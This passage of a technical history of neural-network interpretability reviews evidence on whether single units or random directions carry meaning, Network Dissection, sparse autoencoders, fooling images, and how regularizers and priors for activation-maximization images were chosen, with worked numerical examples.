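When Zeiler and Fergus linked one channel to grass, they assumed that a single channel is the right thing to interpret. The Montreal group had assumed the same about single units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which Fergus, Erhan and Goodfellow wrote with Szegedy, Zaremba and others, tested this assumption. It compared the images that most excite single units with those that most excite random combinations of units, and found that both sets seemed equally meaningful. The paper also introduced adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them.

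### Units as directions

A layer of n units turns an image x into a list of n activations, φ(x). This list can serve as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional "activation space", where each unit is one axis. A direction v in this space is a list of n weights, and an image's score along it is a weighted sum of the activations:

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A unit's activation is the weighted sum in which that unit has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. In a layer with only two units, one for red things and one for round things, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the red unit a weight of 0.6 and the round unit a weight of 0.8.

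| Photograph | "Red" unit | "Round" unit | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| White plate | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Tomato | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |

The photograph of the tomato ranks first for the direction, though not for either unit. In a larger collection, cherries and red balls would also rank near the top, and a viewer would find the theme as clear as "red" or "round".

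A network's design gives some reason to take such mixtures seriously, because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which is a score along a direction. But the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so the axes are not interchangeable with other directions. Only an experiment could show whether training makes the axes more meaningful.

### The control and its weakness

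Szegedy and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on handwritten MNIST digits and AlexNet on ImageNet validation photographs, none of which the networks had seen in training. For each network, they printed rows of the images that most strongly activated single units, followed by rows for random directions. They added short descriptions under the digits, such as "sensitive to lower round stroke" for one unit and "lower left loop" for one random direction. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

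This undermines the common argument that a unit represents lamps because its top images all show lamps and photographs picked at random would not. The relevant comparison is with the top images for random directions. Suppose viewers find a theme in 90% of units. If they also find one in 90% of random directions, a theme in one unit gives no reason to think that unit is special. If they find one in only 20% of random directions, the same theme multiplies the odds that the unit is special by 4.5.

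A theme may be common because similar photographs produce similar activations in the later layers. The ten highest-scoring photographs out of 50,000 therefore tend to resemble one another, whichever direction a researcher picks. Lamps do excite unit 5, but the images don't show that the network uses this unit, rather than some mixture of units, to represent lamps.

Szegedy and colleagues went further and suggested that the space as a whole, not the individual units, contains most of the semantic information. Their evidence is thin, because they also judged the control by eye. They showed four rows of digits for units and four for random directions, and they knew which were which. They did not report how many directions lacked a theme, so there are no measured values for either percentage in the example above.

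The descriptions are loose. Two of the eight list alternatives, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one unit. Nearly every digit in that unit's row is a 2, and a 2 usually has both features, so readers can't tell from the row which one matters. If people can find a description for almost any row, units and random directions will look equally meaningful even when they differ.

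In *"I know it when I see it"*, Offert (2017) took the random-direction control to mean that looking for meaningful features need not produce more meaningful visualizations than looking for arbitrary ones. Offert applied this to activation maximization, which synthesizes images, but Szegedy and colleagues had compared only existing images, so their result does not directly cover that method.

### Crowd workers label the units

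A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT (2014) asked people outside the project to say what units respond to. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to classify objects from ImageNet. The other had learned to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection. Its training data had labels for the scenes but not for the objects in them.

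The group first worked out which part of a photograph excites a unit. They placed an 11 by 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 positions on each of the photographs that activated the unit most, and recorded how much the activation changed. For units after the fifth convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that affected the activation was only about 72 pixels wide on average, little more than a third of the width that can influence such a unit. The group used these measurements to cut the photographs down to the parts that excited the unit.

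Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw the top 60 cut-down images for a unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six categories, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The group mixed in three images that the unit responded to very weakly, and workers had to mark these as misfits before they could submit their answers.

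A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. If a worker wrote "lamp" and rejected 6 of the 60 images, the precision was 90%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Themes in the early layers were mostly colours and simple elements, while objects and scenes became more common in the later layers. After the fifth convolutional layer, the scene network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects, but 115 of its 256 units in that layer did not detect objects.

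This was a clear improvement on researchers describing their own figures, since the workers had no stake in the result and had to count the exceptions. But each worker chose a theme after seeing the images that would be used to score it. Precision also doesn't account for lamps that leave the unit inactive. Most importantly, the experiment included no random directions for comparison, so we can't tell whether 60% is high. Zhou and colleagues cited the 2013 paper for its view that networks spread objects across many units, but did not repeat its control.

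"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" also reports other evidence. When objects were removed from bedroom photographs for as long as the network still recognized a bedroom, the bed remained in 87% of cases. This shows that the network uses beds to recognize bedrooms, but not that any single unit represents them. The objects detected by the most units also tended to be the most useful for telling scenes apart, with a correlation of 0.84. Random directions in the same layer might show a similar pattern, because the whole layer has learned to distinguish scenes.

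A more demanding test used photographs in which people had already outlined every object. The group compared the outlines with the regions where each unit was active and reported very high performance for many units. The theme was fixed in advance, so it could fail on new images. But the term "object detector" was still disputed, as the title of *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) indicates.

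### Network Dissection

Three years later, much of the same group turned the comparison with outlines into a general method. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, wrote that earlier visualizations were "rather qualitative" and did not show how accurately a unit detects a concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured this accuracy without having anyone look at a picture of the unit.

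Network Dissection began by merging five labelled image collections into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, but labels for scenes and textures apply to whole images.

The method runs every Broden image through the network and finds, for each unit, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the labelled image and keeps the area above the threshold. This gives a mask M, which the method compares with the area L that people labelled as the concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

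IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant kind. Suppose there are three such images and the concept is "lamp".

| Image | Lamp pixels | Mask pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

The IoU is 10/40, or 0.25. The false alarm in image 2 and the missed lamp in image 3 both lower it, whereas a missed lamp could not affect the crowd workers' precision.

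Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU with its best-matching concept was above 0.04, and labeled it with that concept. This is a lenient standard. If the mask and the lamps each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. But a higher cut-off would be unfair to large concepts. If sky covers 10% of the pixels and the mask only 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when the whole mask lies on sky. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They summarized each layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of concepts that at least one unit detects.

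Network Dissection also checked its labels against human opinion, using a scene-recognition network with AlexNet's architecture. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. For units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

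### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues then used the score to test the claim from 2013. Replacing the units with random directions should leave the number of detectors about the same if meaningful concepts lie along most directions, but reduce it if training aligns concepts with individual units.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer in the scene network, which replaces the 256 axes with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. A rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. In the two-unit example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turn the tomato's activations (4, 4) into (5.6, −0.8), and the reverse rotation recovers (4, 4). A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer therefore gives the same answers as the original.

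The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further as the rotation increased. In a longer article, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

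The article also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer. The researchers retrained the last three layers of a scene network, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer can therefore lose most of its nameable units and still be almost as useful for classification.

This is good evidence against the general claim that units are no better than random directions, but it doesn't show that Szegedy and colleagues misread their images. The longer article compares the best units and the best rotated directions for five concepts. For most of the five, the units had higher IoU and more consistent top images. For heads, a rotated direction had top images that looked highly consistent, and only its score over the whole dataset showed that it matched the concept less well. Top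 images can therefore hide a real difference, because they show only the extreme end of a direction's range.

The two experiments may also have examined different parts of a network. Szegedy and colleagues framed their question around the last feature layer, whereas Network Dissection needs a map of where each unit responds in the image, which only convolutional layers provide. The rotation also doesn't show that units are the best directions, because it compares them only with random ones, and some other set of directions might match concepts better than either.

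### What the concept list leaves out

A unit can respond consistently to something that has no label in Broden, and its score will then be low. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which explains much of the poor result in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures supplied good labels for only a minority of units. It also affects the comparison with 2013, because Broden probably has no label for a "lower left loop", and a direction that responded perfectly to such loops would count as uninterpretable. The 80% drop was in the number of matches with Broden's concepts, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had accepted any theme they could see.

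The method also keeps only the best label for each unit, which hides responses to more than one concept. One unit in GoogLeNet, a deeper network, responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, add that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being easy for people to understand.

Labelled pixels help distinguish the boat from the water. A unit that responds to ripples will overlap the area labelled "water" more than the area labelled "boat", even if every photograph contains both. But the method only records the unit's responses to unaltered images, so it might still give the label "grass" to a unit that responds to any fine green texture.

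### Directions learned from the data

Recent work on vision networks mostly looks for better directions than the units provide. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of directions, often far more than there are units, and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of those directions. Researchers hope each learned direction will stand for one concept.

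*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) compared single units with learned directions in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its score uses a separate network to measure how similar the images that activate a unit or direction are. In each of five layers, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best direction learned by one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the autoencoder had no more directions than the layer had units. When people compared two sets of images, they agreed with the score about which had the clearer focus 79% of the time.

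The score measures similarity among exciting images, which is close to what Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, so it needs the same control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) supplied one by including untrained autoencoders with random weights. None of the existing measures it tested reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in language models, where autoencoders with partly random weights scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained ones scored 0.90. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity score did not correlate with an automated score that it had checked against human answers. It describes the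 evidence on the interpretability of learned directions as inconclusive.

Klotz and colleagues had more success with measures based on human labels. They matched learned directions to labelled attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then used pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute to check whether the matched directions responded to the change. These measures distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Groups of directions consistently matched the attributes better than single directions did, so a concept that people can name may not correspond to any one unit or learned direction.

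## Regularizers chosen by eye, from Simonyan 2013 to Yosinski 2015

When researchers synthesize an image for a unit, they have to decide how strongly to steer the search toward images people can interpret. Between 2013 and 2015, they mostly tried several settings and kept those whose images looked best.

### The class score and its penalty

Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford applied activation maximization to an ImageNet classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which also proposed gradient-based saliency maps. A classifier has one output unit for each class, so anyone can compare the picture generated for the "bell pepper" unit with a bell pepper, whereas the Montreal group's networks had learned without labels, so nobody knew beforehand what a unit's picture should show.

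The Oxford group looked for the image

I* = arg max S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the network's score for the chosen class and λ sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values, called an L2 penalty. They had subtracted the average training photograph from every input, so an image of zeros stood for that average. The search started there, and they added the average back at the end.

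If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, λ would affect only the contrast of the best image. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so λ can also affect what appears in it. The paper does not give a value for λ or explain how the group chose it. It also does not report how confidently the network classified the finished images, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) point out in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They describe the images as having some recognizable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

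Looks entered the argument openly when the group chose what to maximize. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of each score by the sum over all classes:

P = exp(S) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score S rather than the class probability P, because a search can raise P just by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximizing P and reported that the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

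It is weak confirmation, because a different explanation predicts the same result. The gradient of P is

∇P = P · (∇S − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∇Sⱼ)

If all 1,000 classes are about equally likely at the start, P is about 0.001, and the gradient is roughly a thousand times smaller than the terms in the brackets. A search with an ordinary step size would barely move. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their 2019 survey that this difficulty may explain the poor pictures. Maximizing the logarithm of P removes the factor P from the gradient, and they report that it works well. However, *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent reformulation worked no better than the plain probability. The Oxford group could have tested their explanation by recording whether P rose during the search and, if so, whether the class's own score had risen or the other classes' scores had fallen.

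Maximizing the score also has a drawback. The 2019 survey notes that a search for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to strongly excite the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike. In general, another unit can even end up more active than the chosen one. The resulting picture might look like a convincing antelope without showing what distinguishes a hartebeest.

### Images that fooled the network

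Nguyen and colleagues judged their images by the network's confidence, the probability it gave the chosen class. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, altered a randomly chosen one, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the altered image scored higher.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel could change independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognizable images with the indirect encoding by choosing the ones they liked in each generation, and the ImageNet classifier often gave these images labels similar to their breeders'. The indirect encoding could therefore produce images that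 both people and the network recognized, and Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped for such images.

They got patterns of stripes, blobs and static instead. The table's confidence figures for real photographs come from *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015).

| Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved for a digit classifier, either encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
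| Evolved for an ImageNet classifier, direct encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Evolved for an ImageNet classifier, indirect encoding | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| ImageNet validation photographs, all | – | 60.3% |
| ImageNet validation photographs, correctly classified | – | 86.7% |

The direct encoding did poorly on most ImageNet classes, but for 45 of them it produced static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average photograph plus slight noise, reached 99.99% confidence with images that were also mostly unrecognizable.

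These images may be artefacts of searching parts of image space where the network was never trained. A classifier learns only to separate the classes, so it may assign a class a region far larger than the part that photographs of the class occupy. Training does not control the network's outputs in the rest of that region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks built from max(0, x) units almost always give high confidence far from their training data. Far enough out along a straight line, the scores of such a network change in proportion to distance. If one class's score grows as 3t and its closest rival's as 2t, the gap is t, and at t = 10 the first class is more than 20,000 times as probable as the second. Pixel values have limits, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far, but the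 example shows why a network can be highly confident about an image that doesn't closely resemble anything.

A retraining experiment also supports this reading. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to the ImageNet training set as a 1,001st class and trained a new network. When they evolved images against it, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while error on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6%. Evidently, the network could recognize photographs without assigning high confidence to such patterns. However, confidence probably fell because the network had learned to detect the general style of the indirect encoding, since it also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the fooling class. The features that the old images exploited may have remained. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not prevent fooling.

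The other reading is that the images are real evidence of what the network responds to. Many contain something typical of their class. The "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand, confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it. Some of the patterns also worked on other networks. A second network with the same design but a different random start gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, although both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Agreement between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, was about 20%. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the group also showed in a talk that the images still fooled a classifier when viewed through a phone's camera. Viewing them this way would have destroyed any effect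 that depended on exact pixel values.

People can find some of the same evidence. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the indirectly encoded images to 200 people and asked them to choose between the network's label and a label taken from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that agreement was only about 10% when people chose among all 48 labels, with chance at 2%. They then took ten of the images and offered alternative labels for objects that shared an obvious feature with each image. For example, the network classified an image containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten images,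 agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

The two readings are compatible. The images are faithful in a narrow sense, because the network responds to them as strongly as reported, often for a reason connected with the class. But an orange curve that is enough for a confident "volcano" classification in an otherwise meaningless image may be only one of many features that affect the classification of a volcano photograph. The network's confidence was therefore no better than visual plausibility as the only standard for judging a picture of a unit.

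### Four settings out of 300

The same three researchers, with two others, then looked for ways to get useful pictures from a search that easily produced nonsense. They had already experimented with regularizers for the fooling paper. According to its supplement, shrinking all pixel values by 1% at each step made the images more recognizable and still left an average confidence of 98.6%. With stronger regularization, including more blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but the images were in some cases "more clear".

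Yosinski and colleagues systematized this in 2015. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet, with a top-5 error that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives as 20.1%. Each step of their search first changes the image to raise the activation a, then applies a regularizing operation r:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Writing the regularizer as an operation rather than a penalty allows steps that are not the gradient of any penalty, such as setting chosen pixels to zero. Yosinski et al. investigated four operations.

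L2 decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. It serves the same purpose as the Oxford group's penalty.

Gaussian blur suppresses fine patterns by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why these patterns are so common. In the first layer, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges had an average of 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need much larger weights for the fine ones. Because the gradient passes back through those weights to the pixels, it would favour fine patterns more than their weak presence in photographs warrants. *Feature Visualization* instead emphasizes strides and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

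Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some effect on the activation, so the search tends to fill the whole image with patterns. Clipping blanks out the areas that matter little. The researcher chooses what percentage of pixels to clip.

Clipping by contribution removes the pixels that affect the activation least. Measuring each pixel's effect exactly would mean setting it to zero and rerunning the network, which takes more than 50,000 runs for a 227 by 227 image. Yosinski and colleagues approximated the effect by multiplying each pixel's three colour values by their gradients, adding the products, and taking the absolute value of the sum.

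Too much of any one operation could spoil the images or make the search fail, so the group generated 300 random combinations of settings and looked at the results. They kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. They displayed the four results for the "gorilla" unit side by side and considered the bottom-left setting the best.

| Position in the gorilla figure | Decay per step | Blur width (pixels) | Steps between blurs | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
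|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| Top right | 0.3 | No blur | – | 20% | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

Each combination uses only two of the four operations. The favourite is close to plain blurring. It has no clipping, and its decay is so weak that 1,000 steps would reduce a pixel value by only about 10%, compared with 30% in a single step for the combination at the top right. The paper introduced blur and the two kinds of clipping as new regularizers for this task, but the favourite, which produced most of its images, uses only the blur.

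The paper reports no measurement on which the four combinations beat the other 296, such as the activations they reached or how often someone who didn't know the class could name it. Yosinski and colleagues write that in nearly every case "one can guess" the class from a set of images, but they already knew the answers. An experiment like Zhou and Firestone's would have tested this claim easily.

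They were open about the selection, however, and wrote in the caption of their main figure, which covers eight layers, that they had "hand picked" the images to display diversity and interpretability. A supplementary figure shows one image for every channel in all five convolutional layers, made with the favourite setting. Online, they published nine images for every channel or unit in every layer, including all 1,000 classes. Yosinski (2015), in *Deep Visualization Toolbox*, offers these in a 1.1 gigabyte download, along with the photographs that most excite each unit and their deconvnet projections. Readers could therefore check whether the main figure was typical, which they could not do with the handful of classes in the Oxford paper.

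The method's stated aim also matters in judging it. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to give newcomers and experts "intuitions about the inner workings" of networks, and an unreadable image would not do that. They also recommended viewing all four styles at once. This is a modest safeguard, because a pattern that appears with and without blurring, and with and without clipping, is less likely to come from either operation.

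Yosinski and colleagues also concluded that some units in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers detect things like text, flowers, fruit and faces. They had better evidence for this than the synthesized images, because their software displayed every activation live while a person moved in front of a webcam or loaded new photographs. Although ImageNet has no class for faces, one channel in layer 5 responded to human faces at different sizes and in different poses and lighting, and also to a cat and to lions. A person who steps out of view and watches its activation drop is performing an informal intervention. The group did not report how many channels they had examined this way or how many failed.

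### A worked example with two pixels

The effect of a smoothing regularizer is easiest to see in a unit simple enough to solve by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, measured from the average, and let the unit's activation be 3x₁ − x₂. Light on the left pixel excites the unit, and light on the right pixel inhibits it. Now choose the image that maximizes

3x₁ − x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) − (μ/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

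The first penalty is the L2 penalty. The second penalizes differences between neighbours, as blurring does in effect, and μ sets its strength. Total variation, another smoothness penalty from the same years, follows a similar idea. At the maximum, both derivatives are zero:

3 − x₁ − μ(x₁ − x₂) = 0

−1 − x₂ + μ(x₁ − x₂) = 0

Adding the equations gives x₁ + x₂ = 2, whatever the value of μ. Subtracting them gives x₁ − x₂ = 4/(1 + 2μ).

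| μ | Image (x₁, x₂) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 10 |
| ½ | (2, 0) | 6 |
| 1 | (5/3, 1/3) | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Very large | close to (1, 1) | close to 2 |

Without smoothing, the image matches the weights and correctly shows a dark right pixel. With μ = 1, the right pixel is brighter than average, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that light on either pixel excites the unit. Returning the right pixel to average brightness actually raises the activation from 4.67 to 5.

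The activation alone would not reveal that one pixel of the smoother image has the wrong sign. Much of the fall from 10 to 4.67 occurs because that image is fainter. At the same overall strength as the first image, it would produce an activation of about 8.7, or 87% of the maximum. Clipping the weaker pixel of the unsmoothed image would give (3, 0), which omits the inhibition but does not reverse it.

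The smoother image is still a correct picture of what typically accompanies a high activation, whereas the unsmoothed one shows what causes it. The rowing boat and the rippling water differ in the same way. Yosinski and colleagues interpret their regularizers as a prior p(x), which describes how probable each image is before taking the unit into account. In the example, the two penalties amount to assuming that brightness follows a bell-shaped distribution in which neighbouring pixels have a correlation of μ/(1 + μ), or ½ when μ = 1. If real two-pixel images had exactly this distribution, the average of all images with an activation of 14/3 would be (5/3, 1/3). Neighbours are usually alike, so when the left pixel is bright enough to excite the unit, the right one is usually a little bright too.

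### Selection by looks

One objection to the 2015 procedure is that its images would show recognizable gorillas even if the network mainly relied on something else, because people chose the settings that produced them. Offert calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result.

The objection has a limit, because the choice of settings can't account for the gorilla in the image. There are about 330 million ways to pick four settings from 300, so the choice carries no more information than about 28 yes-or-no answers, and the group used the same settings for many different classes. A blur one pixel wide doesn't specify a gorilla's face. Yosinski and colleagues also point to beetles in their images whose structure spans more than 100 pixels. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels alike, but it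 doesn't arrange parts around a body, so this structure must come from the network. They conclude that a classifier learns some of an object's overall form, not just the details that distinguish it, which is reasonable for the beetles.

The best-looking examples may not be representative of most classes. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that images of bell peppers made with hand-written priors often contain several scattered fragments of pepper. They suggest that the network may have learned only local details, such as shiny green skin, or that a search that changes pixels individually may add another patch of skin more easily than it assembles a whole pepper. Picking the best-looking examples would conceal how common these fragments are.

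Choosing settings by eye can also hide some of the features a network responds to. *Feature Visualization* observes that blurring discourages real edges as well as noise. Suppose a network recognizes gorillas partly by the fine texture of their fur. The favourite setting would suppress that texture and leave the outline, and viewers who expected to see just an outline and a face would think the picture had improved.

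The usual defence of regularization is that unregularized images are worse, because they show the network's response to inputs it never receives. A pattern of static is a poor guide to how a network handles photographs, even when the response to it is real. This is a good argument for some kind of prior, and Hein and colleagues' result supports it.

Later work weakens the case for choosing regularizers by eye. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained networks to give correct answers even after the worst possible small change to each photograph. They then maximized units in the layer before the output with no regularizer. Ordinary networks gave meaningless or hard-to-read images, while the specially trained ones gave recognizable features, which also appeared in the test photographs that excited the same units most.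 The search was the same in both cases, so the noise must reflect something about ordinary networks. Engstrom and colleagues warn that regularizing the images of an ordinary network may suppress features it uses.

An image can also look natural to a person but be unlike the inputs a network normally receives, and the network may not process it as it would a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images.

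Even if this defence justifies using a prior, it doesn't justify choosing the prior's strength by looking at the results. In the two-pixel case, a researcher could measure the correlation between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, find that it is ½, and set μ to 1 without seeing any pictures of a unit. For a deep network, a researcher could choose among the 300 combinations by testing which images best predict the unit's response to new photographs. Yosinski and colleagues instead suggested that earlier priors "may simply have been too weak", and expected that stronger ones, carefully designed or learned from data, would produce realistic images.

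## Making the images look natural, with hand-written and learned priors, 2014–2017

In 2014, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, who had worked on the 2013 class pictures, began designing priors by hand at Oxford to make the images more realistic. In 2016, a group that included Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a learned prior, a neural network trained to generate photograph-like images. The resulting pictures were so realistic that it became hard to tell how much of each one came from the unit being visualized.

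### Natural pre-images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from a photograph's code, the list of activations that the photograph produces in one layer. They searched for pre-images, which are other images with nearly the same code. If two quite different images share a code, the layer has discarded whatever distinguishes them. A longer journal version, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), also applies the method to single units, a form of activation maximization.

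With nothing but the code to guide it, the search returns images full of fine noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore restricted it to natural-looking images, since photographs are what people use these networks on. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image natural, so they used simple penalties as a stand-in and minimized

R(x) + V(x) + C · ℓ(x)

Here ℓ measures how far the image x is from its goal. For a pre-image, ℓ is the squared distance between the image's code and the target code, divided by the squared norm of the target code. For a single unit, ℓ is the unit's negated activation, suitably rescaled. R and V make up the image prior. C sets the weight of the goal relative to the prior, so a small C means strong regularization.

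R keeps the pixels within a normal range. It divides each pixel's strength by a typical value, raises the result to the sixth power, and averages over the image. A pixel at twice the typical strength therefore contributes 64, compared with 1/64 for a pixel at half the typical strength. Mahendran and Vedaldi also set an absolute limit at twice the typical strength, but this was not enough on its own because pixels tended to end up at the maximum.

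V is the total variation, which adds up differences between neighbouring pixels:

V(x) = Σ (h² + v²)^(β/2)

where h and v are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. The exponent β determines whether the penalty favours sharp edges or gradual changes. Suppose brightness has to rise by 8 along a row of pixels, either in a single jump or in four steps of 2.

| | β = ½ | β = 1 | β = 2 |
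|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 8 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| Four steps of 2 | 5.7 | 8 | 16 |

With β = 1, the standard choice, the two receive the same penalty. In two dimensions, however, the penalty for a patch that differs from its surroundings grows with the length of its boundary, so tiny patches are penalized least. Because of strides and pooling, a code constrains the image mainly at scattered points, and "spikes" appeared in the reconstructions at exactly those points. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the image, which the 2014 version describes as "washed out". Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur and made β = 2 their default.

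They chose the exponent by looking at the reconstructions, and their choice went against the statistics of real photographs, which are mostly smooth with occasional sharp edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that exponents below 1 often match those statistics better but make the spikes worse, so a more realistic prior would have produced less natural-looking images. The choice also had a technical basis, because a known weakness of total variation explained the spikes and their positions. But the chosen penalty, like blurring, also suppresses real edges.

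### Jitter

The 2016 version adds jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step of the search. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the idea to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post best known for surreal pictures that exaggerate whatever a network detects in a photograph. The post does not describe jitter. Google released the code two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and a copy of that code, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lists jitter among a few "simple tricks" for "getting good images".

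Jitter works because it spreads the checkerboard patterns that strides and pooling create in the gradient over all pixel positions. It also favours patterns that excite the unit wherever they fall, a mild requirement since an object in a photograph could easily have been a few pixels further to the left. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, however, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune combined jitter and total variation in a slightly different way and judged total variation alone to be just as good. Both groups judged by eye, so comparing scores could not settle the disagreement.

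*Inceptionism* also shows what a weak prior can reveal. Mordvintsev and colleagues required little more than correlation between neighbouring pixels, and their images for the "dumbbell" class showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. A preference for smooth images cannot produce an arm, so the arms must reflect something the network had learned. The post suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but reports no test of that explanation, such as checking whether the network still recognizes a dumbbell lying on the floor.

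### Scoring the reconstructions

Mahendran and Vedaldi write that it is "not immediately obvious" how to assess visualizations quantitatively. They tried several measures, beginning with the error ℓ, which measures how closely a reconstruction's code matches the target code.

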